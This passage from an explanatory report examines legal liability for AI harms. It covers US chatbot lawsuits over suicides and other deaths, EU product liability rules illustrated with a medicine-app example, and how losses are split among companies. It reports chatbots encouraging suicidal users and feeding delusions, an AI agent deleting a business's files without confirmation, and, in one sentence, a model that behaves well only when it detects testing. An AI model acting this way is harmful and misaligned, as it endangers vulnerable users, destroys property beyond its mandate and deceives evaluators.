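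The reforms did not remove the problem. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed. Inspectors often pick risky audits, so that figure overstates the failure rate for audits generally. A deficiency also means that the auditor lacked enough evidence, not that the accounts were wrong. Still, the findings suggest that even licensed auditors with detailed standards cut corners, and that a public inspector can catch them.

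Product certification is a closer parallel to auditing a framework. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants worldwide that were filled with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, had approved the company's quality system. The inspectors announced their visits in advance, and the company hid the evidence before they came. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's top court later held that certifiers of such devices had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the products, though they had to act on signs of a problem. EU law now requires unannounced audits of these manufacturers at least once every five years.

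Licensing is one remedy, and the FRONTIER Act would require it for verifiers of the largest developers. A licence gives an auditor something to lose, if the licensing agency is willing to revoke it. Another remedy is for the regulator to assign the auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Under the ordinary system, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates when 59% actually did. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the factories then polluted less.

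The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much assigning auditors would have achieved without the repeated measurements. It is also easier to measure smoke than to judge whether a company adequately reviewed its safeguards. But the result is the best available evidence that the way auditors are hired affects whether they tell the truth. Illinois could copy much of the design. The state already charges large developers for the cost of administering the Act, so it could collect audit fees the same way and choose the auditors itself. A second team could then repeat a sample of the developer's safety tests, which would give the state some evidence about the model as well as the company's paperwork.

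## What must an injured person prove in a United States court?

If an audit reveals that a developer skipped a safety test, the state may fine the company, but anyone the model has hurt still has to sue for compensation. Many people suing over chatbots claim both negligence and product liability, because American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product.

Whether a court treats a chatbot as a product or a service affects what jurors consider. In a product case, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, they may examine what the company trained the model to optimise and which safeguards it left out. In a service case, they ask whether the company behaved as a reasonable provider would. The firm considers the service approach more favourable to defendants.

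### Is a chatbot a product?

For decades courts treated software as a service and handled disputes about it under the user agreement, as McWaters and Stubblefield explain in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (2026). Courts have also been unwilling to call ideas products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had trusted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had accepted as products and pilots use as tools. A chatbot resembles both, because it conveys ideas and people use it as a tool.

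The first major ruling on chatbots came in a lawsuit brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III of Florida, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots imitate fictional people. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her allegations. Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He became attached to a character from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without it. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In his last messages, Sewell asked the character what it would say if he came home right then, and it urged him to do so.

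Character Technologies, its two founders and Google asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the May 2025 ruling did not find anyone liable.

| Issue | Ruling in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Product | The app is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" |
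| Free speech | The judge was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that the chatbot's output is speech |
| Duty of care | Garcia's allegations were sufficient, because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
| Missing warning | The claim could proceed, because Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers |
| Deceptive practices | The claim could proceed, because many characters insisted that they were real people |
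| Google's role | Google might be liable as the maker of a component, or for knowingly helping Character Technologies |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed, because the conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law and was not directed at Garcia |

The alleged design defects included the lack of age checks, the lack of any way to report a problem, and characters that stuttered and said "uhm" like people. The distinction between design and expression is easy to apply to an age check but hard to apply to a chatbot's manner of speaking, because the company designed it, yet it reaches the user only as words.

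Google has asked a court to dismiss *Gavalas v. Google*, a lawsuit over the suicide of a Florida man who used its Gemini chatbot. It argued that the family's complaints about design are really complaints about what the chatbot wrote, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). If courts accept this argument, product claims may cover little more than features such as age checks, and a family would have to prove that the lack of such a feature caused the death. That would be especially hard when the user was an adult.

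Garcia's case never reached a jury. The judge refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal immediately, and in January 2026 all the remaining defendants agreed to settle. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC17 News reported, but the terms were not immediately available. The order does not bind other courts. Eric Goldman, a law professor who is sceptical of such lawsuits, warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's might give claimants "false hope".

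### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product, used in a foreseeable way, is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits. It considers how likely and serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what new problems it would have caused.

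States differ in which test they use. Many require the claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. California lets a claimant use either test. Under risk-utility, a California claimant only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This helps someone suing an AI developer, because the developer has the results of the tests run on its system.

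Suppose a man tells a general-purpose chatbot over several weeks that he is thinking about suicide. The chatbot gives him a crisis line number several times, but it never interrupts the conversation, and its replies gradually shift toward saying that his life is hopeless. He dies by suicide, and his family sues.

Under the consumer-expectations test, the family would argue that nobody expects a homework and email assistant to agree with a suicidal person. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, rely on this test in their case against OpenAI. The company would answer that ordinary people have no clear idea how reliably software can recognise suicidal intent. California courts allow the test only where jurors can judge from everyday experience how safe a product should be, and apply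 the risk-utility test to more technical questions. The family's argument is strong if the chatbot encouraged the man, but weaker if it only failed to notice a hint.

Under the risk-utility test, the family would propose an alternative design, such as a detector that reads the whole conversation, stops it when the danger is high and connects the user to a crisis service. The company would point to false alarms. Suppose the detector reads 10 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. If it catches 90% of those and wrongly interrupts 0.1% of the rest, it interrupts 900 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones each day.

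There would be eleven mistaken interruptions for every correct one, but most would only annoy a novelist or a nursing student, while some of the 900 correct ones might prevent a death. The company's better argument is that an abrupt interruption could drive away a lonely person who has nobody else to talk to. Whether this happens is a question for psychologists, and a developer that had tested several kinds of interruption would be in a much better position to make the argument than one that had tested none. The family could also ask whether the company already had a working detector. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content without ending the conversations.

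John McGinnis, a law professor, objects to strict liability for AI because courts see the victims but not the people the technology helps, as JURIST reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). This is a reasonable objection to making developers pay for every injury, but it is less persuasive against the risk-utility test, which lets a company prove those benefits.

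A claim over a missing warning is cheaper to bring because the family need not propose a new design. But the family must show that a warning would have changed what happened, and a small notice at the bottom of the screen might not have done so. Garcia's claim was more plausible because a parent who reads a warning can take the app away.

### Duty, statutes and custom

A negligence claim avoids the question of whether the app is a product, but the claimant must show that the company owed a duty of care. American courts seldom hold one person responsible for another's suicide, except where someone such as a hospital had custody of the person who died. Garcia's lawyers argued that Character Technologies' control of its app was similar to custody, but the judge found no legal authority for this. She relied instead on a broader Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk, and can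 control it, must take precautions. Garcia had alleged that Google employees warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words, and that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot made by the same two engineers.

The claimant must then prove carelessness, and showing that the defendant violated a safety statute can help. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a court can treat the violation itself as carelessness if the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm they suffered. In some states, or when the claimant or the harm doesn't quite fit what the statute was meant to cover, the violation is only evidence that the jury may consider.

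California's law on companion chatbots fits this doctrine well because it requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. SB 53 fits badly because its purpose is to prevent catastrophes, so a family could not easily use a skipped test for bioweapons risks to prove negligence in a suicide case.

Some claimants rely on criminal statutes. Of eight ChatGPT cases described in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), four allege that OpenAI broke California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. It is difficult to prove that the company acted deliberately, because a company can be careless about what its chatbot might write without wanting anyone to die. Garcia relied on a Florida statute against simulating sexual activity online in front of a child. The judge let that claim continue,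 mainly because neither side had properly argued whether the statute covered the chats.

Industry custom also counts as evidence of what care is reasonable. If most chatbots stop a conversation about suicide and one does not, its developer will have to explain why. But following the custom is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat owner lost barges in a storm, and radios would have warned the crews. Few tugs carried radios for this purpose, but the court still held the owner responsible because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. British regulators likewise do not always accept good practice as enough to show that a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

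A company's own records can help either side. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) advises developers to keep test results as "a crucial defense", which they are if the company acted on them. If the company did not respond to a report that predicted the injury, that report may be the claimant's best evidence.

### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

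In California, an injured person must show that the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, but not that it was the only cause. This helps families who sue over a suicide, because a suicide rarely has a single cause. It also exposes them to painful questions about the rest of the person's life. Before several social media trials in California, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

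Chat logs give these families unusually detailed evidence of what the person asked and how the chatbot replied, often up to the last hour. But they don't show what the person would have done without the chatbot, or after a better answer. In the imagined case, the company would argue that the man ignored the crisis line every time. The family would reply that the chatbot kept talking with him while he ignored it, and that repeating a phone number didn't undo the chatbot's encouragement.

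Companies also argue that a person's free choice breaks the chain of causation. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts have often accepted similar arguments from film and game companies.

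The usual reply is that a later choice does not excuse a defendant if that choice was the danger the defendant should have guarded against. This reply is stronger for suicide, where the user may have told the chatbot the plan, than for a shooting that the user planned without telling it. It is strongest once someone has warned the company. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge issued an emergency order requiring OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended for several weeks, after his former girlfriend claimed that ChatGPT was feeding his delusions about her (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was liable, but OpenAI would find it hard to call any later harm by the same man unforeseeable.

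### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods of suicide, offered to help write a note, and told him "That doesn't mean you owe them survival" when he worried about his parents. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms by using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and getting around its safeguards.

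In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court grouped his case with eleven others (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). This lets one judge handle the questions the cases share. The court named the group the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but the name is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the claimants' side (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). None of the cases had produced a verdict by early December 2026.

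A related federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. His estate claims that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI asked the federal court to defer to a state case about the mother's death. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April because the state case might not settle every issue, as the Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His ruling concerned only which court should hear the claims.

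The claims now extend beyond suicide and violence. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Such a case may be easier to prove, because a doctor can testify about whether the schedule was dangerous and whether following it caused her death.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general sued it on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. A state suing over deceptive claims can generally avoid the question of whether an AI system counts as a product, and need not prove what caused a particular death.

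### The social media verdict

On 25 March 2026 a California jury found YouTube and Instagram's owner, Meta, liable to a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. She said that features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay had addicted her and caused depression and suicidal thoughts. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had let the jury hear the case by treating the companies' design choices as their own conduct, separate from users' posts.

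The jury found the companies negligent, and McWaters and Stubblefield point to a 2023 ruling in the California social media cases that the platforms "are not 'products'" for product liability claims. Epstein Becker Green's description of the verdict as applying "product liability logic" to an algorithm is therefore only loosely true, and the verdict does not help a claimant who needs a court to call ChatGPT a product. It shows that jurors will blame software design for a psychological injury, even when the companies point to other causes.

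One jury's verdict does not bind any other, and higher courts may overturn it. An appeals court has already limited who can use the same argument by refusing to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. K.G.M.'s argument also applies only partly to chatbots, because she could blame the scrolling without blaming any particular post, but most chatbot complaints are mainly about what the chatbot wrote.

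### When the loss is only money

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in an Illinois federal court in March 2026, concerns a financial loss without injury to anyone's body or property. The insurer alleges that a woman who had settled a benefits claim used ChatGPT as her lawyer to try to reopen it, and that the insurer had to pay to respond to her filings. Since a negligence claim for such a loss would probably fail, Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with its contract, abusing the legal process and practising law without a licence.

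These claims avoid one obstacle but face others. Interference with a contract normally requires the defendant to know of the contract and intend to disrupt it. OpenAI's staff presumably knew nothing about the settlement, so the insurer needs a court to treat the company as knowing what a user typed into its chatbot. The complaint notes that ChatGPT scored 297 on the bar exam without being admitted to practise anywhere, but passing an exam is not practising law. Drafting tailored legal papers for a particular dispute comes much closer.

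### Free speech and Section 230

The First Amendment protects speech from government restrictions, including damages that a court awards under state law. In *Garcia* the defendants argued that users have a right to receive a chatbot's words. The judge agreed that a company can assert its users' rights, but said the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She doubted that such output expresses any human choice.

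*Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), by the free-speech group FIRE, called this approach too narrow. The objection has merit, because people read chatbot answers for information and ideas, and a government that could freely punish those answers could control what people learn. But even if chatbot output is speech, some of it may be unprotected. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on encouraging suicide but upheld a ban on assisting it, which can cover words alone if they enable the death. Under that distinction, a family would have a better claim against a chatbot that supplied instructions than one that merely agreed with a despairing user.

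Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In September 2026, Google used it to defeat a lawsuit accusing the company of falsely advertising its app store as safe, because the claims concerned scam apps made by other people (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). A chatbot developer could argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote in the training data. This argument is weak when the model composes a new reply, because the statute does not protect a company that helped create the content, but it is stronger when the chatbot quotes a web page. The *Garcia* order does not discuss Section 230.

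### Misuse and terms of service

In its answer in *Raine*, OpenAI relies partly on misuse as a defense. A manufacturer generally has to plan for misuse it can foresee, but it is not responsible for every strange thing a customer does. Teenagers lie about their age, and people ask for forbidden information by claiming it is for a story. A developer that has published research on such tricks can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen them. The user's own fault may still reduce the award. If a California jury set damages at $10 million and put 30% of the fault on the user, the company would pay $7 million.

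Terms of service are a weaker defence to claims for death or injury than to claims by a business that has lost only money, because American courts generally don't let a seller disclaim liability to consumers hurt by a defective product. Minors can often cancel contracts, as Garcia did on her son's behalf. Any terms Soelberg accepted would be a weak defence to a claim over his mother's death, because she was not the one using the chatbot.

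### Bills that would settle the product question

Garcia testified before a Senate committee in September 2025 and criticised chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids" (Garcia, 2025). Later that month, Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that waive these rights. Congress has not passed the bill, and like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current term ends.

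Under the bill, a family would not have to argue that software is a product, a question the European Union has already settled by statute. The family would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A statute cannot remove a constitutional defence, so Google could still argue that a claim about design is really a claim about speech.

A 2025 Rhode Island bill would make a developer pay for injuries to people who were not using its model if the model's actions would count as negligent or intentional had a human done them. AI Frontiers compares this approach to strict liability. Courts would presume that the AI had whatever state of mind the claim required, unless the developer proved otherwise. That would remove the obstacle posed by words like "deliberately", but only for bystanders. Soelberg's mother might have benefited from such a law. Adam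 Raine's parents would probably still have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability.

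## What does the European Union's new product liability law change?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lists software among the products whose manufacturers are strictly liable for defects. In explaining its bill to the Bundestag, the German government confirmed that this includes AI systems, regardless of how a company supplies them. American courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot is a product.

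The new law is a directive, which binds governments, so each member state has to turn it into national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A directive from 1985 still governs older products.

Suppose a Munich company launches a health app in Germany in January 2027 that uses a language model to answer questions about medicines. The app warns people who take warfarin, a blood thinner, to avoid ibuprofen because the combination can cause internal bleeding. In March the company replaces the model in an update. In April a woman on warfarin asks whether she can take ibuprofen, and the app tells her that a week of it is fine. She is hospitalized with a bleeding stomach and misses two months of work.

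### Damage

Article 6 covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The woman can claim her lost wages because they result from an injury. Her health insurer can take over the claim for any hospital bills it paid. Compensation for pain depends on national law, and Germany's draft law allowed it under the country's ordinary civil-law rules, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

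Only natural persons can claim for their losses under the directive, and property they use exclusively for work doesn't count. A laptop used for both work and family photos is covered, but any data used for professional purposes is not. The joinery whose invoices the AI agent deleted would therefore get nothing. Its unpaid carpenter would get nothing either, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will have to pay for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. A job applicant rejected by biased software also has no claim under the directive.

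### Defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. How careful the company was doesn't matter. A claimant also doesn't have to propose a safer design, which many American states require.

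The Munich company might point to a notice saying that the app does not give medical advice. The court would consider the notice, but a company that sells an app for questions about medicines can foresee that people will act on the answers. The court must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release. If the app had learned the bad advice from other users' conversations, the company would find it hard to deny responsibility for it.

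If the company corrects the app in May, the better version doesn't by itself prove that the April version was defective. But the court must consider any recall or similar safety measure, among other circumstances.

The company's most interesting argument is that information, not a product, hurt the woman. BVMed (2026), a German medical technology association, notes that the German bill does not treat the content of digital files, such as e-books, as a product. In 2021 the EU's top court rejected a claim by a reader of an Austrian newspaper, which had advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it meant minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. But a newspaper only prints its columnist's advice, whereas the company built the app to compose advice itself. The woman should win this point, though no court has yet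 decided it under the new law.

### Who has to pay

The Munich company is liable because it developed the app and sells it under its own name. The developer of the language model may also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU. None of them can use terms of service to limit what they owe her.

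An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### Disclosure and presumptions

The woman has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the company holds most of the evidence. Under Article 9, she first has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her conversation with the app, her hospital records and a pharmacist's statement should be enough. The court must then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters if the evidence is a million lines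 of test logs. The company can also request evidence from her, such as her medical history.

These orders will be new to many European courts. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the directive goes further than the country's existing rules on producing documents, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Countries will also apply the orders differently. According to Inside Privacy, Denmark's draft lets courts make a defendant compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's draft limits orders to how existing evidence is presented and rules out fines.

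Article 10 then requires the court to presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use

If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but proving them is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is so complex. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

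### The same claim with and without the test records

In the first version of the case, the company hands over all its records, which show that it tested both models on 500 questions about dangerous combinations of medicines. The old model wrongly approved 2 of them and the new one approved 40, or 8%, but the company still released the update. The woman argues that nobody expects an app for questions about medicines to approve one dangerous combination in 12, and the court finds the app defective. Bleeding is a typical result of combining warfarin and ibuprofen, so the court presumes that the defect caused her injury. The company could avoid liability by showing, for example, that she had an ulcer that would have bled anyway.

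If the company had kept logs showing that the app displayed a clear warning and the woman dismissed it, the court might have reduced or refused her compensation, because Article 13 allows this when the injured person was partly at fault.

In the second version, the company refuses to hand over the test records. The court then presumes that the app was defective, and the company has to prove that the app was safe. This would be hard without the records, and a judge would have good reason to distrust any other tests the company offered, so a company gains little by hiding damaging records.

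The causal link is slightly less certain in this version, because the directive presumes it once a defect "has been established", and a lawyer could argue that a presumed defect has not been established. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that Poland's draft rules out this argument by treating a presumed defect the same as a proven one. If a German court accepted the lawyer's argument, the woman could still try to prove causation from her hospital records.

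The bigger weakness is that Article 9 covers only evidence the defendant has. A company that never tested its update has no test records to withhold, so the court can't presume a defect on that ground.

### How a safety duty helps the injured person

Safety duties can fill part of this gap. If EU medical device law required the app to meet a safety standard before release, and the woman shows that it did not, the court presumes that the app was defective. This resembles the American doctrine of negligence per se, except that the breach is evidence of a defect in the product rather than of carelessness by the company.

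The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems could later have the same effect. If the app is a medical device that needs an outside safety check, those duties won't apply to it until August 2028. Companies won this postponement in 2026, and until it ends, injured people can't rely on those duties for a presumption.

Many breaches will not trigger the presumption that a product is defective. The requirement must be mandatory, which excludes the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. It must also concern the product's safety and aim to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A developer that reported a cyberattack late would have broken a safety duty, but this would not help a woman with a bleeding stomach, because the duty does not aim to prevent that kind of injury.

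Complying with legal requirements helps a company much less than breaching them helps the claimant. Under Article 11, compliance is a defence only if following a legal requirement caused the defect, so a company that meets every requirement can still be liable for an unsafe app.

### Why updates count

A kettle manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the kettle was probably safe when it reached the market and became dangerous later, perhaps because someone repaired it badly. Unlike a kettle manufacturer, a software company can often still change its product after release, so Article 11 withdraws this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Control includes being able to supply updates.

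The Munich company can't avoid liability by proving that the app was safe in January. It would also be liable if it had never changed the app but had failed to supply an update needed to keep it safe, for example after doctors discovered a new drug interaction.

Apps launched before 9 December 2026 remain under the old law, but a later update may bring them under the new one. According to the directive's preamble, a product counts as newly released when an update substantially modifies it. Such an update could be a new model that changes what an old chatbot does and makes it riskier in ways the company had not foreseen.

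The directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. This protects a student who shares a medicine app as a hobby, but probably not a business that gives its app away. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) doubts that a free download from a company's website would qualify, because the business context seems to matter more than the price. The directive's definitions support this view, since they recognise that commercial supply can be free of charge. A company that builds free software into a product it sells is also liable for that software's defects.

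### Could anyone have found the defect?

A company can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. AI developers often say they can't predict what their models will do, so this defence might seem to excuse them from most claims.

It probably won't. The EU's top court ruled in 1997 that the old directive's version of this defence depended on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the manufacturer knew or what its industry normally did. It is also not enough for a company to show that it could not predict one particular answer. Researchers have known for years that language models sometimes give false medical advice, and the Munich company's own test found 40 examples. Even if nobody could have foreseen the exact sentence the woman read, it was possible to discover that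 the app sometimes approved dangerous combinations.

Whether the defence succeeds will depend largely on how courts describe the defect. Almost every developer could have discovered that "the app sometimes gives dangerous advice about medicines", but almost none could have discovered that "the app approves ibuprofen when a user mentions warfarin, a bad back and a holiday in the same message". The broader description fits the law better, because Article 7 concerns the safety of the product, not single answers. The defence is more plausible for a new kind of failure that no existing test could reveal, such as a model that behaves well whenever it detects that it is being tested.

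Even then, the defence may not last long. If the manufacturer still controls the product, the defence under the directive also depends on what people could have discovered during the period of control. If researchers publish the new failure in May, the company would struggle to use the defence against a user hurt in June, though it might still use it successfully against one hurt in April.

Some countries will not allow the defence. Finland's draft law omits it, as its current law does, while Germany, Croatia and Hungary are among the countries keeping it in some form. A government may also remove the defence for specific categories of product if it can show that this serves the public interest. For example, it could remove the defence for medical chatbots alone, after notifying the Commission and waiting up to six months.

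### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sued for negligence under national law. A court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's carelessness had caused the system's harmful output. Businesses as well as individuals could have used the directive, and it would have covered losses other than injury and damage to property or private data. The rejected job applicant and the joinery could both have relied on it, though the joinery would still have had to prove that someone was careless.

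In February 2025 the Commission decided to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, saying it foresaw no agreement. Industry representatives argued that the new product liability law already dealt with the problem (Euronews, 2025). The Commission also argued that more liability rules could discourage innovation and investment, according to *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* by Lagodinsky (2025), a Green member of the European Parliament. One Liberal member had earlier told colleagues that many stakeholders knew of no case that existing law would fail to cover (Agence Europe, *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*).

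That is true only in the sense that the joinery and the applicant can already sue somebody under national negligence law. But that law often gives them no way to find out what happened inside the software.

Axel Voss, the German conservative who was guiding the proposal through Parliament, told Euronews that companies would now face a patchwork of 27 national systems. An aide to Voss, quoted in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive*, said the proposal imposed no new duties on how companies design AI, because it applied only after harm had occurred. The patchwork argument is somewhat overstated. The proposal would have harmonised rules of evidence but left each country to decide what counts as carelessness, so much of the patchwork would have remained.

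In September 2024, a study for the European Parliament on the proposed *AI liability directive* recommended that the EU replace it with a regulation on liability for all software. Because a regulation applies directly in every member state, it would have addressed Voss's complaint better than the directive he was defending.

The dispute returned in October 2026, after AI agents had attacked outside organisations. Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law, but Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Act is a poor substitute for a liability law, though, because its fines don't compensate anyone.

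### Which countries are ready

At least four of the 27 member states had adopted laws implementing the product liability directive by early December 2026. Reed Smith listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania in the summer, and Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. The total may be higher, because Slovakia and the Netherlands had bills in parliament by the summer. Wolf Theiss found in late November that Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania had still not finished implementing the directive. Reed Smith found no public sign of progress in Spain, Portugal, Greece, Luxembourg or Malta in the summer.

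People in countries that are late in adopting the directive can't normally enforce it against a private company. They have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively to products released after 8 December, but other countries' laws might not cover products released between that date and the day the laws take effect. If the woman on warfarin lived in Vienna and Austria still had no new law, she might first have to argue that the app was a product.

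## Who is responsible when several parties, or an AI agent acting alone, caused the harm?

The EU's new product liability law doesn't cover the joinery's deleted records, so the joinery would have to sue for negligence or breach of contract. The likely defendants are the bookkeeping firm that used the AI agent and the software company that developed it. Suppose a court accepts that deleted files are damaged property and values the loss at $1 million. Suppose it also finds the software company 60% at fault because its agent deleted the files without confirmation, and the bookkeeping firm 40% at fault because it gave the agent access to everything and kept no backup.

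### Dividing a $1 million loss

Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, so the software company owes $600,000 and the firm $400,000. Under joint and several liability, each company owes the full $1 million until the joinery has received that amount. The joinery could collect all of it from the software company, which could then demand a contribution of $400,000 from the firm.

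The two companies may also have agreed on a different split. The software company's terms might require the firm to indemnify it, that is, to cover its losses from claims over the agent. The joinery never accepted those terms, so it can still sue the software company, but the firm would have to reimburse whatever the software company paid.

| Rule | If both companies can pay | If the firm has only $100,000 |
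|---|---|---|
| Several liability | Software company pays $600,000, firm pays $400,000 | Software company pays $600,000, firm pays $100,000, joinery loses $300,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with contribution | Software company pays $600,000, firm pays $400,000 | Software company pays $900,000, firm pays $100,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with an indemnity from the firm | Firm pays $1 million | Software company pays $900,000, firm pays $100,000 |

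The choice between several liability and joint and several liability mainly determines who bears the loss when a defendant cannot pay. Joint and several liability can be harsh on a rich company that was only 5% at fault. But several liability leaves the shortfall with the joinery, which did nothing wrong and had no say in whether the firm was insured, while the software company could have made insurance a condition of sale.

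English law and the EU's product liability directive generally make companies jointly and severally liable if they caused the same damage. American states differ. California uses joint and several liability for economic losses such as the joinery's, but several liability for pain and suffering.

Contracts can also protect the company that was more at fault. If the joinery collects the full $1 million from the bookkeeping firm, the firm will want $600,000 back from the software company. The software company may reply that its terms cap what it owes a customer at one year's subscription. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of British MPs and peers, complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to weaker deployers. The Future of Life Institute (2023) argued that providers should bear more liability where they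 know things about a system's training or testing that the operator doesn't.

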